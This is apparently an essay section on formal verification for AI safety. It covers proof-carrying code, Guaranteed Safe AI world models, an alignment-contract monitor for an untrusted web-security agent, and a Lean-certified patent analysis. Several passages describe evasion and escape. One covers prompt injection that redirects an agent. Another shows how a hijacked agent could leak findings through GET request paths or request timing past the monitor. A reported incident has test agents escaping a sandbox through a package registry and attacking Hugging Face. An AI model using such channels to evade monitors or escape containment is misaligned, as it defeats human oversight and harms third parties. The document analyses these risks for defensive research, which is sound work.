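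Code review depends on a reader noticing the mistake, and reviewers missed the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL for two years. Klaus and colleagues add that fuzzing detects only visible failures, so it can miss a wrong result that causes no crash. A proof would catch such a result only if the specification covers it. Trying to prove code correct also uncovers ordinary bugs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents working with almost no human help produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Because the agents also wrote the specifications, the number of theorems doesn't show how much of what the engineers wanted was proved.

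Nobody has good figures on how much verification adds to the cost of software. Hickey calculated a ratio but withdrew it the same day, when a second run changed it by a factor of 52. He spent at least 37 hours working with the agents over the last five days or so of the work, which is far less than a verified system used to need but still considerable. Testing is getting easier as well. In July, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) described an AI model that set up fuzzing for the original zlib, work that had previously needed specialists.

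It makes sense to use both proofs and tests, and to aim the tests at the parts no theorem covers. Both bugs in lean-zip were in such parts, as were most of the vulnerabilities in Kobeissi's count. Bhargavan says a main benefit of verification is that reviewers can concentrate on much less code.

The newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025) distinguishes two remaining problems. A specification can leave out part of the physical world, such as how long a computation takes. People may also not know how to state what they want, or how to tell whether a specification states it. Hickey's method addresses the second problem by starting in ordinary language. The person writes down the objective, AI agents look for gaps and contradictions in it, and the person settles the open questions in a recorded interview before anyone writes code. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, answered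 the questions himself in his project, so it is little evidence of how the interview would go with a customer who has never seen a specification.

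## AI-produced work without a complete formal specification, 2023 to 2026

A proof can settle whether a sorting program is correct, because that depends only on lists of numbers. Whether a self-driving car will stop at a red light also depends on the brakes and the road. An engineer can write a mathematical model of both and prove a theorem about the model, and a kernel can check the proof. People still have to establish by measurement that the model fits the real car.

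### A proof about a car, and a road the model left out

Suppose a car is d metres from a stop line and moving at v metres per second. In the model, braking takes 6 metres per second off the speed every second, so the car needs v²/12 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the controller applies this rule:

```
keep the same speed    if v² ≤ 12 · (d − 0.1 · v)
brake                  otherwise
```

The theorem is that a car that starts with v² ≤ 12d never crosses the line. That condition means the car still has room to stop, and the proof is that it always stays true:

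- If the controller keeps the speed, the car travels 0.1 · v metres before the next check. The rule allows this only if the condition will still hold afterwards.
- If the controller brakes, v² falls by 12 for every metre the car travels. So does 12d, and the condition still holds.
- Since v² is never negative, 12d is never negative either, so the car never passes the line.

On ice, braking slows the car by only 2 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 100 metres to stop, but the controller starts to brake about 35 metres from the line, so the car crosses it at about 16 metres per second. The theorem and its proof are still correct, because the model did not include icy roads.

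The engineer can repair the model by assuming only that braking slows the car by at least 2 metres per second every second. The same proof works with 4 in place of 12, and the car now brakes much earlier, even on dry roads. But the new theorem doesn't cover a slicker road or a faulty distance sensor. A careful reader can find a formal statement that doesn't match what was intended, but noticing that the model leaves out a road condition requires knowledge of roads.

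### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful AI systems should run only if they come with a proof that they meet requirements set by people. They revived proof-carrying code for this purpose. An AI system may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, so the check works whether or not the system shares human goals.

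Tegmark and Omohundro also want to extend the idea from programs to machines. Secure hardware in a drone, a graphics chip or a DNA synthesiser would check a proof before the device acts. People would write the specifications with help from AI. They doubt that the verified systems would be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, developers would train a network, extract the algorithm it has learned, and write that algorithm as ordinary code with a proof.

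Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, argue that AI of human-level generality can be controlled only if its safety is proved. A computer has finitely many states, they argue, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate the property, and a capable AI system may find it. This is correct for a formal property of a computer, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, so nobody can check them all one by one when n is large. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody has a proof. The argument also covers only the computer's states, not physical conditions such as ice on the road.

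Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the programme a more general form with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. For the car, this is the rule for braking.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, such as never crossing the stop line.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

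The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4 someone has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. They also rank specifications from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that contains everything people might want in every situation.

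Engineers write models and specifications of this kind by hand for aircraft controllers and some functions of self-driving cars. Far fewer exist for general AI systems. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy version of Tegmark and Omohundro's extraction step. An automated method analysed a trained network that adds numbers and wrote Python code for the same task. A Dafny proof then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

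*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of extraction as a research direction, along with world models that have formal guarantees, which it says "remain challenging to construct". It also explains why extraction may lose some of what a network can do, using the analogy of a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

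### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he writes, people could not collect good enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about biology, saying that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think doing so can replace work on AI safety.

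The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had also objected that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. Quantum gravity, for example, appears to make no difference to today's AI systems. This answers Goertzel's objection better than Dickson's, since the car slid on the ice because of missing data about the road, not because of unknown physics.

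On missing data, they reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Agustin Martinez Suñe also objected to Dickson's description of the approach, because the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

The formula is useful, but it requires a very accurate model. The car's controller makes 36,000 checks an hour, so ε must be below about one in 3.6 million for the guarantee to hold for an hour with 99 percent probability. Somebody has to estimate ε from data, and the estimate is good only if future roads resemble the ones in the data. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same criticism of safety testing. They write that a million miles of safe driving may tell us little once other drivers start to behave more aggressively around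 the car.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models must be too. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The system's world model may also be inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

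The best defence of world models is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. For example, an engineer who reads that braking reduces speed by 6 metres per second every second can ask whether that holds on ice.

### Objections about specifying harm

People also have to write down what the system must not do. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

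They suggest narrower substitutes. A specification for a self-driving car can contain traffic rules and a ban on collisions, and one for automated medical research can limit the potency of any pathogen the system designs. An accurate and readable model of people's behaviour seems out of reach, so the world model can list a range of possible reactions, and the verifier has to check the specification against each of them.

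A commenter on the proponents' post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could apply the approach to human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it. This is hard because a short list of possible reactions will leave some out, and if the list includes everything a person might do after reading a message, hardly any message will meet the specification.

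Sceptics tend to make an exception for software. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called most of the programme immature or "essentially vaporware" but thought that AI could help make software secure. In late 2025 the newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI) became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Its editor still liked the 2024 paper but found it "very scifi" and wanted to concentrate on easier work in AI security. The editor also felt that "guarantee" didn't fit a defence with several imperfect layers.

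### A contract for an agent nobody trusts

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) apply machine checking to an AI agent's actions. In their example, a security firm has an agent look for weaknesses in a client's website. The client permits only two kinds of web request, GET and HEAD, which normally fetch information without changing anything. The agent may send at most 10,000 requests, only to the client's own sites, and may report only to the firm's dashboard.

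A contract turns these terms into five tests. The target must be in scope, the action must be on the allowed list and not on the forbidden list, the total must stay within budget, and any declared disclosure must go to a permitted destination. A monitor between the agent and the network blocks any proposed action that fails one of these tests. If a malicious page tells the agent to send its findings to an attacker's server, and the agent obeys, the monitor blocks the request because the server is out of scope.

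The main theorem is that the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract, whatever sequence of actions an agent proposes. The proof is by induction on the sequence. The empty record satisfies the contract. A blocked action leaves the record unchanged. An allowed action has passed all five tests, given everything before it, so the longer record still satisfies the contract. Lean checked a formal version. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent, which may be incompetent or under an attacker's control, just as a kernel's check does not depend on who wrote a proof.

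David and colleagues separate this theorem from their assumptions about deployment, which Lean did not check. They assume that the monitor receives a correct description of every relevant action before it happens and can stop the action. This is hard to achieve. For example, web traffic is already encrypted when it reaches the operating system, so a monitor there can't tell a permitted GET request from a forbidden POST request.

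The model also omits a request's full path and contents, though it records the destination. If an attacker controls the client's site, a hijacked agent could hide its findings in the path of an ordinary GET request to that site, and the monitor would allow it unless the surrounding software declared the disclosure. The agent could also send a message through the timing of its requests. David and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of leak. They developed the theory but did not build or test the enforcement system, so the work is good evidence that the proof can leave out the agent, but it provides no evidence of how well a real monitor would work.

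A real escape in July 2026 depended on this kind of assumption. According to Kang and Kim, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got out through the environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people who validated the environment had treated the registry as a channel for downloading packages, but an agent could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid safety proof based on that assumption would not have prevented the escape.

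Kang and Kim conclude that a safety proof needs everything a mathematical proof needs (a sound checker, a consistent logic and the right definitions) and also a model that fits the deployed system. Proofs about the zeta function don't need such a model because, they write, the function "is not deployed anywhere". An attacker will search for places where the model fits the system poorly.

### A patent analysis with a model's judgements inside

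*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the approach to legal work. A patent claim lists the elements of an invention, and a product infringes the claim only if it has every element or a legal equivalent. In Koomullil's system, a language model or similar software splits the claim into elements and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the product's documents. Lean code then combines the scores into a coverage figure and produces a certificate. Lean's kernel checks the certificate, and an audit confirms that it uses only the three standard axioms.

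If a claim has three equally weighted elements that don't depend on one another, and the model scores them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the coverage is 75 percent. If the model misreads a data sheet and scores the third element 0.90 instead, the coverage becomes about 92 percent, and the new certificate is just as valid. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which does the arithmetic correctly but can't check whether the user typed the right numbers.

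He reports that Lean has checked the calculation of coverage from given scores, but the theorems for the other uses, such as deciding whether a company is free to sell a product, are mostly informal sketches. The only case study uses a fictional claim about a memory module, with no court decision to compare it with.

Koomullil argues that developers in other fields could also separate the steps that need a language model from those that a verified program can do. That is sensible, because nobody then has to look for errors in the verified steps. But an ordinary spreadsheet can also average three scores correctly. The difficult part of the patent question is judging whether the product has the third element, and the program takes that judgement as an unchecked input.

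### Where the model carries over

People can accept work without relying on its author if three conditions hold:

1. **The check is cheap** compared with producing the work.
2. **The specification is complete.** Whatever passes the check is good enough for its purpose, without further judgement.
3. **The checker is isolated.** The author cannot change the checker, the specification or the evidence that the checker receives.

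Mathematics with an agreed formal statement meets all three. Other fields meet them only in part:

| Work | Cheap check? | Complete specification? | Isolated checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, if it comes with a proof | For small, well-defined functions, but seldom for whole products | Yes, if the author can't edit the build or its settings |
| Hardware | Yes for a design with proofs, but a finished chip needs physical tests | Often for the logic, less often for heat or wear | Yes for the design; for the chip, someone other than the maker must test it |
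| Data analysis | Yes for the calculations | Seldom, because someone must judge whether the method suits the question | Only if the data come from someone other than the author |
| Empirical science | Sometimes, but repeating an experiment can cost as much as the original | No for general claims about the world | Yes, if another laboratory does the test |
| Legal work | Yes for arithmetic and for whether a cited case exists | For some tax rules, but not for words such as "reasonable" | Yes for the logic, but the author may supply the facts |

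A proof checker can verify only part of a data analysis. Suppose an AI system reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points in a trial. Anyone with the data can recalculate the average, and a proof assistant can check a theorem about the statistical method. Neither check shows that the nurses took the readings correctly or that the researchers assigned patients at random. Kang and Kim argue that there can be no proof checker for what a machine learns from data, because the right answer depends on the world rather than on mathematical definitions.

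Some scientific claims can be checked without relying on the author. If an AI system proposes a molecule that should bind to a certain protein, a laboratory can make the molecule and measure whether it binds, without knowing how the system chose it. Showing that the molecule is a safe medicine, however, takes years of trials and requires people to decide which side effects are acceptable.

In law, the tax code comes closest to a specification. Koomullil mentions Catala, a project that turns tax statutes into programs. Patent claims are harder to specify because lawyers argue over what the words mean, and two experts can reach different conclusions about the same product. Comparing the language model's scores with past court rulings on patents would test them, but Koomullil leaves that for future work.
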